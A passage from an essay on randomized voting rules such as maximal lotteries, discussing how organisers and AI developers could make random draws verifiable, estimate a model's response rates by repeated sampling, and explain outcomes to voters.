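*A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports, from its author's personal experience, that most voters strongly dislike random dictatorship for two reasons. The first is that it gives minorities a chance of winning, which the author considers a poor objection. The second, which the author takes more seriously, is that voters cannot tell whether the draw was honest, because somebody who dislikes the result could discard it and draw again. In the essay vote, an organiser who wants A and can secretly repeat the draw once raises A's chance of winning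 from 38% to 62%.

A similar problem arose in vote counting. Under the single transferable vote, any votes a candidate receives beyond the number needed to win go to other candidates. Australian officials used to pick the ballots to transfer at random. Critics objected that a recount could not reproduce the result, and Australia switched to transferring a fraction of every ballot.

Rivest and Shen note that election audits already need random numbers that the public can trust, and that a maximal lottery could use similar methods. For a single draw, the organisers could:

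1. Publish the anonymous ballots and the probabilities, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.
2. Assign a range of numbers to each option.
3. Announce when and how they will generate the number, for example with the public dice roll described earlier.
4. Make the draw once, in front of witnesses.

The order matters. An organiser who assigned the numbers after rolling the dice could choose the winner.

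If every answer requires a random draw, the process has to be automatic. At the start of each day, the developer could choose a secret number and publish a digital fingerprint of it, which would let users detect a later change without revealing the number. For each draw, the system would combine the secret number with one supplied by the user. The developer would publish the secret number the next day so that users could check their own results. Bodenschatz and colleagues see this kind of transparency as an advantage of machines, because outsiders can inspect a program's code and records, whereas people are bad at behaving randomly and sometimes cheat when they flip coins.

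This does not work if training has built the probabilities into the model, because there is no separate draw to inspect. Outsiders can only send the same request many times and count the answers. After 1,000 requests, they could estimate a refusal rate of 16% to within about 2.3 percentage points. That would reveal a large departure from the vote, but not whether a particular refusal was due to chance.

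### Explaining the result

In *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) distinguish between explaining how a voting rule works on any set of ballots and explaining why it produced a particular outcome. They prefer to explain how the rule works, because someone can invent reasons for an outcome afterwards to hide a bias. They warn that randomized rules become hard to explain when they rely on results such as the minimax theorem, as maximal lotteries do.

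Ebadian and colleagues suggest adding a simple random step to a familiar rule. For example, each option's probability could be its share of the Borda points, which would give the essay voters A 28%, B 37% and C 35%. Most people could follow that calculation, but the rule uses chance even when voters agree. If all 100 voters ranked A over B over C, B would still win a third of the time. The rules were tested on simulated ballots, not on people, so it remains unclear how much a simpler explanation would increase support.

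The outcome of a maximal lottery is easier to explain than the procedure. If there is a Condorcet winner, organisers can say that it beat every other option. In the essay vote, they could say that if the model always gave the same response, most voters would prefer a different one, whichever response it was. They could add that the probabilities were chosen so that no other option beats the lottery on average.

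Questions about the exact probabilities are harder to answer, especially since an option's probability can fall when more people rank it first. The urn process described earlier may be the best way to explain the procedure without mathematics.

Organisers should also describe the draw in concrete terms. Keren and Teigen's results suggest that people will readily approve of "an equal chance" but then object to an actual coin toss. A developer who won support by promising "an equal chance" might lose it when the draw takes place.

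If people still reject chance, they could use Rivest and Shen's GTD, which always selects the option with the highest probability in the maximal lottery. Across the 10,000 elections that Rivest and Shen simulated, voters preferred GTD's winner to the randomized rule's by a net total of ten votes, so the two rules were practically tied. About 64% of these elections had a Condorcet winner, which both rules always elect.

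GTD loses the guarantee that no rival rule can beat it on average, and it fails reinforcement. In the essay vote it always selects B, as the Borda count and Schulze's method do.
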